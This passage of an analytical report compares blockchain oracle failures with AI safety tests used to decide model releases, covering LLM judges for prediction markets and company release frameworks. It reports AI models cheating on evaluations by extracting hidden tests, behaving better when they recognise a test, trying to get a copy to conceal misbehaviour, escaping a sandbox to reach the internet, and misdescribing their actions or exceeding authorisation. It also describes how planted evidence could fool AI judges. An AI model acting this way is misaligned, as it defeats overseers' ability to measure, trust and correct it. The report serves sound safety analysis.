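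He also doesn't explain who runs the model. The nodes of a blockchain must all get the same result, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time, as Caldarelli (2025) points out in *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* Setting the model's randomness to zero reduces the variation but can make the answers worse. An outside operator would therefore run the model and report the verdict, which would make the operator another oracle. Allen and colleagues describe hardware and cryptographic proofs that can certify that a given program produced a given output from a given input. Such a certificate could show that the promised model gave the verdict, but not that the articles it read were true.

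The companies that host models also retire old versions. If a market is on an event several years away, the model chosen to judge it might no longer be available by then, unless the market's creator chose one whose weights anyone can download.

### Four tests

Four tests measured how often language models reach the result on which a market actually settled. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, from the oracle company Chainlink, describes a system that rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected full web pages through a search service, and had GPT-4o answer from them. UMA (2025) ran its Optimistic Truth Bot on live markets alongside the people who propose results. Wen and colleagues tested five models with web access on markets that had already gone through a dispute. Kota's Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*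 (2026), used questions from Kalshi, whose own staff settle its markets.

| Test | Questions | Judge | Agreement with the official result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chainlink | 1,660 Polymarket markets, each with over $100,000 traded | GPT-4o | 89.3% |
| UMA | Over 3,000 live markets | Truth Bot | about 78% |
| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | Five models, tested separately | 71% to 90% |
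| Kota | 1,189 Kalshi questions | Three models, alone and combined | 76% to 83% |

Accuracy varied widely by subject. Chainlink's system got 99.7% of sports questions right, but only 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. The Truth Bot reached 99.3% on sports and asset prices, for which it writes a short program that fetches the number from an exchange or a sports data service. It scored 72% on "mention" markets, such as how often Donald Trump would say a certain phrase at a rally. In Kota's test, the combined models scored 92.9% on sports and 58.0% on questions about companies. Answering No to every question in the test would have scored 59%.

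Models therefore did best on markets that an ordinary data feed could have settled, and made more mistakes on the questions for which a contract needs a judge that can read text. Even Chainlink's overall figure implies about 178 wrong answers, in markets with a combined trading volume of at least $17.8 million.

Chainlink's score may also be inflated. Kota notes that the company didn't exclude markets whose results GPT-4o might have seen in training, and that heavily traded markets get more press coverage than most. He tried to avoid the first problem by using only markets that closed in May 2025 or later.

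UMA's earlier agent, which ran on a local computer, was only about 60% accurate, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025). The new bot's accuracy is 78%, or 95% excluding markets that ended in an even split or a ruling of "too early". UMA designed the bot to hold back when the evidence is thin, so many of its errors are delays. These make traders wait, but they don't send money to the wrong people, as a wrong Yes does.

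None of the four tests used a model released in 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest model in Wen and colleagues' comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the official result in 88.0% of the disputed markets, compared with 78.4% for GPT-4o. These scores probably understate what current models could achieve as judges, though better models would help less with mistakes caused by missing or false evidence.

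### What the official result is worth

These tests score a model on whether it agrees with the official result, which can be wrong. A model that answered No to the Ukraine mineral deal in March 2025 would lose a point, although no deal existed. Kalshi's results can also be wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a Kalshi market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. Kalshi settled it on the first figure in *The New York Times* and kept that result when the newspaper published a higher figure the next day, so a judge that waited for the correct figure would lose a point.

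Wen and colleagues report the most impressive figure, because all their markets had been disputed. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's result in 232 of the 259 markets (89.58%). But UMA reports that more than 80% of its disputes are about timing, when someone has proposed a result too early, and such a market may be easy to settle once the event is over. If the same share holds here, only about 52 of the 259 disputes concerned anything else. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA in 27 markets, so in the worst case, where all 27 were among those 52, it disagreed on about half of the hard cases.

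The researchers prompted the models to use only information from before UMA's decision. A prompt can't guarantee that they did, and a web page that reported the payout would have revealed the answer.

The human benchmark is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. UMA compares its bot with people by noting that 98.2% of human proposals go undisputed, which may be the source of Allen and colleagues' accuracy figure. An undisputed proposal is usually correct, but it can also be a mistake that nobody noticed.

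Models might also help by drafting better rules before anyone bets. Astral Codex Ten calls this the most interesting proposal for preventing disputes, because a model can write pages of edge cases that a person would find tedious, though it might also hallucinate one. Wen and colleagues found that models could hardly predict disputes from the wording of the rules, which is discouraging for this proposal.

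### When the evidence is missing

Many errors in Kota's test began with the web search. For each question, the models received up to ten web pages and had to answer Yes or No from those alone. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten pages mentioned him, and all three models answered No because his name was missing from the lists of hosts.

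Another question was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of the year. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models identified these as forecasts and again answered No. A third question was whether the first budget bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The pages implied a cut of about $825 billion, but all three models answered No because no page confirmed that the bill had become law.

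In each case, the models treated missing evidence as evidence that the event hadn't happened. Kota suggests letting them reply that they can't tell, as UMA's bot does when it answers "too early". Forcing an answer is risky because the effect depends on how the question is worded. Suppose a law lifts a restriction on an AI system when a model answers Yes to "Have tests shown that this system is safe?" A model that defaults to No would keep the restriction in place when evidence is missing. If the question were instead "Has anyone found a serious danger in this system?" and a No lifted the restriction, the same default would lift it for a system that nobody had examined.

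Chainlink attributes many of its own errors to problems with time. GPT-4o had trouble working out whether a page was written before or after the event it described, and counting things over a period, such as Elon Musk's posts about Dogecoin in March. Putting explicit dates in the question helped. Chainlink adds that journalists rarely publish the counts and exact sequences that such questions need, so a model may have no suitable source.

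### Repeatable mistakes

Running a language model several times on the same market can miss answers that differ from UMA's, because the model may give the same answer each time. Wen and colleagues ran each model three times per market. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 249 of the 259 markets, and its majority answer differed from UMA's in 28. Its answers varied in only ten markets, so in at least 18 of those 28 it gave the same answer all three times.

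*Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, from Gensyn, a company that builds blockchain systems for AI, argues that such errors can be exploited. Language models tend to make the same kinds of mistakes, such as siding with the more confident account, and an attacker can learn these patterns with little effort. This counts against Hall's claim that predictability is enough. Anyone who knows that a model answers No when confirmation is missing can look for markets where the confirmation is likely to come late, and buy No. Other traders may notice and adjust the price, but a law that acts on a model's verdict has no market price to adjust for the error.

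### Several models together

Kota also tested whether several models judge better than one. He used DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model, which appears as GPT-5 Nano in the thesis text but as GPT-4o in the tables. In the first arrangement, each model answered separately, and software combined the votes, giving more weight to confident answers. In the second, each model then read the other two models' answers and reasoning and could revise its own answer before a final vote.

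Separate voting scored 83.43% and the best single model scored 82.42%, a difference of about 12 questions out of 1,189. Kota calls this difference significant, but the statistical tests he reports don't compare the vote with a single model.

If three models are each right 82% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote should be right about 91% of the time. Kota's simple majority vote reached only 82.93%, because the models tended to be wrong on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Similar training may explain part of this overlap, as Kota suggests, but he also gave all three models the same web pages. If those pages omitted Glen Powell, voting could not recover his name. Two bridge verifiers that read the same nodes have the same weakness.

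After discussion, the models scored only 76.11%. Kota attributes this to a confident but mistaken model talking the others out of correct answers, but his counts don't support this well. Across all three models and 1,189 questions, discussion changed just 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That net loss of two can't account for a gap of about 80 questions.

Before the discussion started, the three models' unanimous answers were already less accurate than those in the separate-voting run, at 80.24% compared with 88.34%. This first step was supposed to be the same in both runs, so something other than discussion must have differed, perhaps the prompt. The experiment shows that discussion didn't help, but not whether it did any harm. Kota cites earlier research in which debate raised three models' accuracy on arithmetic from about 70% to 95%. The difference makes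 sense because models can check one another's sums line by line but can't check a reading of ambiguous news reports that way.

Disagreement among Kota's three models was a useful warning of error. They split on 211 questions, and the majority was right on only 58% of them. When all three agreed and were confident, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.87% of the time. Kota therefore proposes settling the confident, unanimous cases automatically and sending the rest to people. He chose the confidence threshold on the same questions he used to measure accuracy, so accuracy might be lower on new questions.

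A simpler rule that escalates only split votes would miss most of the errors. The majority vote was wrong on about 203 questions, and all three models had agreed on about 114 of these.

### Opponents with money at stake

Nobody stood to profit from deceiving the models in these four tests. Wen and Kota used markets that had already closed, as Chainlink apparently did. UMA's bot worked on live markets but only posted its recommendations on the social network X. In *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (2025), UMA stresses that the bot put no money at risk. Caldarelli, using evidence up to mid-2025, found only a few pilot projects. In one later design, a hackathon project listed by Chainlink, token holders would delegate their UMA votes to a committee of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, which would abstain if the models disagreed.

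People have tried at least once to win money from an AI judge. In the Freysa game of November 2024, players paid for each attempt to persuade an AI to release a prize, and one of them succeeded.

Hall's design would make some attacks easier to prepare, because the model, its version and its prompt are public. An attacker could run the same judge in private and test false articles on it until one worked, much as the bZx attackers could rehearse on a copy of the blockchain. Kota puts the cost of a verdict from UMA's bot at roughly half a cent. At that price, 10,000 rehearsals would cost about $50. The attacker would still have to get the article into a source that the judge reads, which is hard if the prompt names several major newspapers and easy if the model searches the open web.

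Separate voting offers limited protection, since a false article in a shared set of pages reaches every model. If the article fools two of the three models, Kota's rule would send the case to a person because the vote is split. If it fools all three, the false verdict goes through. Caldarelli cites a study by Xian and colleagues (2024) in which combining several models' answers improved accuracy by up to 17.7%, even when almost 40% of the oracle nodes were malicious or unreliable. This result is encouraging for cases where an operator lies about a model's answer, but it doesn't address false evidence.

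UMA's bot has an unusual safeguard that checks its answers against Polymarket's prices. If the price implies at least an 85% chance of the opposite result, the bot treats its answer as unsafe and tries again. After four failed attempts, it answers "too early" and waits. This catches bad data, because traders often know the result, but it also makes the bot partly reliant on the market it is judging. Someone who pushed up the price of the wrong result in a thin market might be able to delay a correct answer, though apparently not reverse it.

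### Letting people overrule the model

Gensyn proposes combining an AI judge with a token vote. The model gives the first answer, and voters can overturn it only with a large supermajority. Let ε be the share of first answers that are wrong, α the share of votes needed to overturn an answer, and q the share that an attacker controls, and assume that everyone else votes honestly. The attacker can then succeed in two ways:

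- If the model is right, the attacker has to overturn its answer, which requires q to be at least α.
- If the model is wrong, the attacker only has to block the correction, which requires q to be more than 1 − α.

Raising α makes the first attack harder and the second easier. Gensyn gives each attack a score, its probability multiplied by how small a share of the votes it needs, and defines vulnerability as the larger of the two:

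max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

The vulnerability is smallest when α = 1 − ε, where α is the share of votes needed to overturn the model's answer and ε is the model's error rate. A model that is wrong 5% of the time should therefore need a 95% vote to overturn it. By this measure, its vulnerability is 4.75%, compared with 50% for UMA's current system, where Gensyn assumes that bettors can influence both the first answer and the vote.

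Whether the 95% rule is an improvement depends on the attacker's share of the votes. Someone with 60% always wins under a simple majority, but under the 95% rule they win only when the model errs in their favour, which happens at most 5% of the time. Someone with 25% never wins under a simple majority if everyone else is honest, but under the 95% rule they can block the correction of any mistake that benefits them. An attacker of this size is a realistic possibility, since Gensyn puts the main holder in the mineral deal vote at more than 25%. On political questions, where Chainlink's system was wrong 15.7% of the time, the formula gives a threshold of about 84%, so 16% of the votes would be enough to block a correction.

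The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't influence how often the model is wrong. An attacker who can plant evidence can choose when the model errs, and the supermajority rule then makes the false verdict harder for honest voters to overturn. Gensyn acknowledges that manipulated sources need separate treatment and leaves them for later work.

### What AI cannot check

Caldarelli argues that AI can improve oracles but can't solve the oracle problem. Models can flag a price that departs from its usual pattern, compare many reports, score sources by their past accuracy, and turn a news article into a yes-or-no answer. All of these methods filter information from other sources. If a source is false and nothing available to the model contradicts it, the model passes the falsehood on, possibly with a convincing explanation. Using several models may not help when information is limited,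 because models with similar training can all produce the same made-up answer.

Caldarelli adds that an AI component doesn't replace any of the existing ones, so people have to trust one more thing. This is true of a filter placed in front of a price feed, but less clearly true of Hall's proposal, where the model would replace the token voters. Traders would rely on the model's maker, its operator and whatever search engine finds the articles, instead of on anonymous voters with bets on the outcome. Some might reasonably prefer that. Human voters also depend on sources they can't verify, so Caldarelli's argument doesn't show that an AI judge is worse than a vote.

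In the Paris thermometer case, a model that checked neighbouring stations would probably have flagged the spike. But the rule named a single station, so a model that applied it faithfully would still have given the false reading. The model could have acted on the discrepancy only if the rule had let it reject the named source, which would have given it the kind of discretion that Hall wants to avoid.

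Caldarelli also asks who is responsible for a wrong verdict. A token holder who votes with the losing side pays a penalty, but a model has nothing at stake. Supra, the oracle provider in the Bonzo Lend theft, has proposed that operators of AI judges put down deposits, which they would lose for incorrect or malicious answers. When its judges can't reach a confident agreement, the question can go to human arbitrators or a vote. Kota's results suggest that this safeguard could miss errors, because the models had all agreed on more than half of the questions that his majority vote got wrong.

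## AI safety tests as conditions for releasing AI systems

AI companies already decide whether to release models partly based on test results, and AI systems carry out some of the tests. This is the closest existing practice to a ban that ends when an AI finds a system safe. The companies set their own rules, and people at the companies make the final decision. But those people rely on test results, and some recent results changed a great deal depending on the scoring method or on whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

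### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open new ones. Under the framework, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

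A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards. The release decision therefore depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which is harder to measure than the model's ability.

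Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and one covers systems that automate research. A developer whose model crosses a threshold should make "a strong argument" that the model won't cause the related harm. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge these arguments.

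The research threshold is the most exact. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic measures that progress by "effective scaleup", which combines more computing power with better methods. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase, the threshold requires an 81-fold increase in one year, as much as two normal years would bring.

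Even so, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

Anthropic used to promise that it would bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has treated the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for instance if it has a model above the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay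 lasts until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The delay could therefore end because a rival caught up, without any new evidence about safety.

### Who decides

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who assesses the risk | Internal experts, in a Risk Report every three to six months | The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders |
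| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy | The company's leadership, which can reject the group's advice |
| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

At Anthropic, the board and the trust must themselves approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic must also get an outside review if a model crosses the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, calls that threshold a very high bar, so the first condition for outside review will rarely apply. The outside reviewers publish their criticisms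 but can't block a release.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. A search in November found no published replacement, and OpenAI was still rating new models as High or Critical that month. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before its public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but the document does not specify how often it does.

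### Three readings of one model

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains METR's usual measure, the time horizon. The model attempts more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and METR calculates how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model fails more than half the time.

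GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

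| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three figures come from the same set of attempts, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. The interval for the middle figure runs from less than two working days to more than five working years, because METR had no data on several of the longest tasks after discarding the attempts that involved cheating.

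It isn't obvious which method is right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could also have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success overstates the model's skill at the task, though breaking into a marking system is also a worrying skill. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still did not believe that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

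If a law allowed the release of any model with a time horizon under 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would qualify under METR's standard method but not under the other two. Under the standard method, cheating would also help a model qualify, because each task it cheated on would lower its measured time horizon.

Test scores can also understate a model's abilities because the testers didn't draw them out fully. Anthropic said in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one. It considered a large underestimate unlikely.

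### Errors in the tests

Test questions can be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, which developers used for years to compare models, is a set of 500 programming problems with automated tests that check whether a solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly could therefore have scored up to 16 percentage points too low. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

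FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions from the research institute Epoch AI, had a similar problem. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version and reported that it had fixed errors affecting 42% of the questions. Professional mathematicians had written the questions, and leading AI companies cited the scores.

Both test sets measure ability, and a wrong score on either mostly embarrassed someone or misled a customer. An error in a test set that decided whether a ban applied would do more harm. The errors in these two sets were also relatively easy to find, since a reviewer can run a rejected program or check a proof. A reviewer has no similar way to check the answer to a question about whether a model would deceive its operators.

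### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently because of it. Price feeds and rain gauges don't have this problem. Rain falls the same way whether or not an insurance contract depends on the gauge. Eisenberg exploited a lender's reliance on the price of Mango's token, but the token itself could not detect that reliance.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to place models in situations where they could secretly break a rule or withhold information. The researchers read the reasoning that the models wrote before acting. Over one experimental training run, the share of cases in which that reasoning showed awareness of a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The models misbehaved less when the researchers added remarks about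 being tested to the reasoning, and more when they removed them.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. Testers would measure a rate of 4.9% if it recognised 2% of tests, 4.0% if it recognised 20.6%, and 0.5% if it recognised 90%. The measured rate falls about tenfold between the first and last cases, although the model behaves the same in ordinary use. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that recognises a test may still break the rule.

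The 20.6% figure includes only cases where the model wrote down its suspicion, so the true rate could be higher. Researchers can at least read the reasoning a model writes down, and OpenAI now checks during training how far its monitors can rely on it. METR praises OpenAI for not training its models to make that reasoning look better, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

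METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In its report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, METR concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them.

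A rule that lifts a restriction when a model passes a test can't account for METR's reasoning, because any fall in detected misbehaviour counts in favour of lifting the restriction. A human evaluator can ask what caused the fall, but may not be able to find out without access to the company's internal systems.

### When the developer's own models do the testing

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its research that Claude models lead under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures something close to the research threshold in Anthropic's policy.

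Nothing suggests that the ratings are biased. If Claude does tend to overrate or underrate work by Claude, the bias would affect the level more than the trend, provided that the same version rated both months. A change of version between them could by itself produce part of the rise. People could check the ratings by rating a random sample of the same work without knowing who did it.

The companies plan to rely more on such methods. Anthropic intends to keep records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and troubling behaviour, including by AI. It also warns in its policy that models used inside an AI company might be able to influence their successors' training and manipulate evidence about their own safety. Once AI does much of the analysis, Anthropic recommends assuming that much of the key evidence might be suspect.

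Two models from one company share training data, methods and engineers. Even Kota's models, from three different companies, tended to get the same factual questions wrong. A judge built on the same base model as the system it examines might rate a harmful answer as harmless for the same reason the system produced it.

AI testers are still useful, especially when they find flaws. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teams of its agents had tried to break through its defences and discovered previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Engineers could confirm and repair each flaw, so it didn't matter much whether they trusted the agents. But a release condition depends on a report of no flaws, which engineers can't confirm in the same way because the agents might have missed a flaw or concealed it.

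### The pause of September 2026

The Brotli flaw became known while OpenAI was deciding whether to restart its own paused work. On 20 September, a research model in training got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work without internet access. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring software flagged this after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. This was its second pause in two months. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first in August.

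The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI set this condition, decided when it was met, and gave no measure of confidence.

OpenAI's pause in training was short. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, dates the restart to 1 October, six days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. By then, OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet and fixed the flaws its agents had found. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

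A day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Their review didn't cover the changes OpenAI made during the September pause, and the Reuters report mentions no outside check of those changes.

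This is probably the closest case so far to a restriction that ends because of evidence from AI. The company's models did part of the testing, and the restriction ended soon afterwards. People made the decision, but they worked for the company that wanted to resume.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because of internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also continued working beyond what the user had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

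OpenAI hasn't published that bar as a number. The High and Critical levels in its framework concern what a model can do, while GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were in how it behaved. Jain said that a model that gives up easily on hard tasks is less useful, but that training it to persist can make it more likely to exceed its instructions. Someone had to decide how much of that risk to accept for a more useful model, and a fixed list of tests might not have stopped this release unless whoever wrote it had foreseen the problem.

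OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, after a delay of nearly two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats why OpenAI held back the earlier version but gives no results for the new one on the same tests. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first of OpenAI's public models rated High for the risk of AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The company expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

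### Repeated tests, outside testers and human decisions

Defenders of the present practice can point out that no single test is decisive. Anthropic updates its Risk Reports every three to six months, and OpenAI reviews a model at each stage, so a later test can catch what an earlier one missed. OpenAI can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers if a later test reveals a problem. Repetition helps most with random errors and much less if a model recognises every test of a certain kind, since each repetition then has the same fault.

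Outsiders also test and review AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company. But outside testers depend on the access a developer gives them. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

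The best argument for the present practice is that people can refuse to act on a number. METR looked at 11.3, 71 and 270 hours and decided that none was good enough. A smart contract would have acted on whichever figure its code specified, as Moonwell's contract did with a price of $1.12. OpenAI likewise withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even though no published threshold required it to.

People can use the same freedom to approve a model. Bloomberg reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can approve a report that their own experts criticise. This doesn't show that commercial pressure decided any release, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence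 against it. But a company that applies its own test can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February when it stopped promising to meet the strictest safeguards unilaterally.

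## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

OpenAI's managers could refuse to act on a test result, but the contracts in the earlier cases acted automatically on the data they received. The table lists eleven of those cases and where each failed, using the five points from the crop insurance example: wording, world, source, judge and execution.

| Case | What failed | Who gained | How long the false state lasted | What people undid |
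| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bZx, second attack (2020) | World: a thief moved the price | The thief, about 2,381 ETH | One transaction | The thief kept the money |
| Venus (2022) | Source: the price feed stopped near its minimum | Borrowers who pledged almost worthless LUNA | Almost six hours | Venus planned to cover the shortfall from its own fund |
| Mango Markets (2022) | World: a trader moved the price | Eisenberg, about $110 million | Under an hour | He returned about $67 million |
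| Ukraine mineral deal (2025) | Judge: voters recognised a deal that didn't exist | Holders of Yes contracts | The ruling stood | Nothing, as Polymarket refused refunds |
| Zelensky's suit (2025) | Wording: "suit" had several meanings | Holders of No contracts | The ruling stood, though either answer was defensible | Nothing |
| Myrnohrad map (2025) | Source: an unauthorised edit | Holders of Yes contracts | Less than a day | The map, but only after the market had paid |
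| Moonwell (February 2026) | Execution: a missing multiplication | Liquidators and borrowers | About five days | Moonwell proposed to repay borrowers over time |
| Paris thermometer (2026) | Source: probable tampering | Bettors, including one who made about $21,000 | Minutes | Nothing |
| KelpDAO (2026) | Source: altered nodes | Thieves, about $292 million | 46 minutes, until KelpDAO paused its contracts | About 31% of the proceeds frozen or intercepted |
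| Bonzo Lend (2026) | Judge: the signature check accepted zeros | A thief, about $9 million | 45 minutes | The foundation promised to make users whole |
| Ostium (2026) | Source: false prices from an intruder | A thief, about $24 million | Seven rounds of bets | Ostium promised a recovery plan |

The KelpDAO times and percentages come from BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026), an analysis by a security firm.

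Five of the eleven failures happened at the source, but this doesn't show that sources fail most often, because these cases are unusually large or well documented. Disputes about wording are probably much more common than one row suggests, given how often traders contest Polymarket bets.

Most of the false reports were gone within a day, but that was too late to prevent the losses. The Defiant's *Bonzo Lend Loses $9M on Hedera in Supra Oracle Exploit* reports that the thief needed eight seconds to borrow against the false price. None of the contracts reversed its own action when the correct figure came back. Where victims recovered money, people arranged it separately, for example through a settlement at Mango or an emergency council at Arbitrum. A law that lifted a ban on an AI system would likewise need a separate way to restore the ban, because correcting the verdict would not switch the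 system off.

A false report can also do harm beyond the contract that accepted it. After the KelpDAO theft, BlockSec traced the stolen tokens to the lending service Aave, where the thieves deposited 89,567 rsETH and borrowed 82,620 WETH, a token form of ether. Aave's oracle still priced rsETH as if ether fully backed it, and Aave lent up to 93% of the value of this collateral, compared with 72% at the lender Spark. LayerZero announced "zero contagion" the day after the theft, but its statement was about other applications on its messaging system.

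The borrowing emptied some of Aave's lending pools. Aave then froze WETH on five blockchains, including three where the thieves had not borrowed anything. These markets held about $6.7 billion, and most of the people affected had never used rsETH. The effects of a mistaken finding that an AI system is safe could spread in the same way. If several countries accepted one judge's verdict as proof under their own laws, a single mistake would release the system in all of them.

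### The arithmetic of a release that cannot be reversed

A crop insurer can tolerate occasional mistakes. If its contract wrongly pays out $20,000 in 1% of checks, the insurer loses an average of $8,000 over 40 checks.

Suppose instead that a law permanently lifts the ban on an AI system the first time a judge passes it. The system is dangerous, the judge examines it every quarter, and each time there is a 1% chance that the judge passes it by mistake. Ten years contain 40 checks, so the chance of a false release is

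1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

If five developers each submitted a dangerous system every quarter for ten years, a judge with a 1% error rate would make 200 checks and have about an 87% chance of approving at least one of the systems. To keep the ten-year risk from a single system submitted every quarter below 1%, the judge could make no more than one mistake in about 4,000 checks. If a judge makes no mistakes in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, so the regulator would need roughly 12,000 trials without a mistake on systems already known to be dangerous. The tests of language models as oracles used a few thousand questions at most and found far higher error rates.

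Requiring three judges to agree would nearly eliminate the risk if their errors were independent. All three would be wrong at one check in a million, for a ten-year risk of about 0.004%. But the judges might have been trained on similar data or all rely on the same file from the developer. If a shared weakness makes all three wrongly pass the system at 0.2% of checks, the ten-year risk is 1 − 0.998^40, or about 8%.

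The law could also require a system to pass two checks in a row. With one judge, the effect depends on whether its errors persist:

- If errors are independent, the ten-year risk falls from 33% to about 0.4%.
- If a judge that has just made a mistake has an even chance of repeating it at the next check, the risk is about 18%.
- If the judge always repeats its mistake, the risk is about 32%, so the second check achieves almost nothing.

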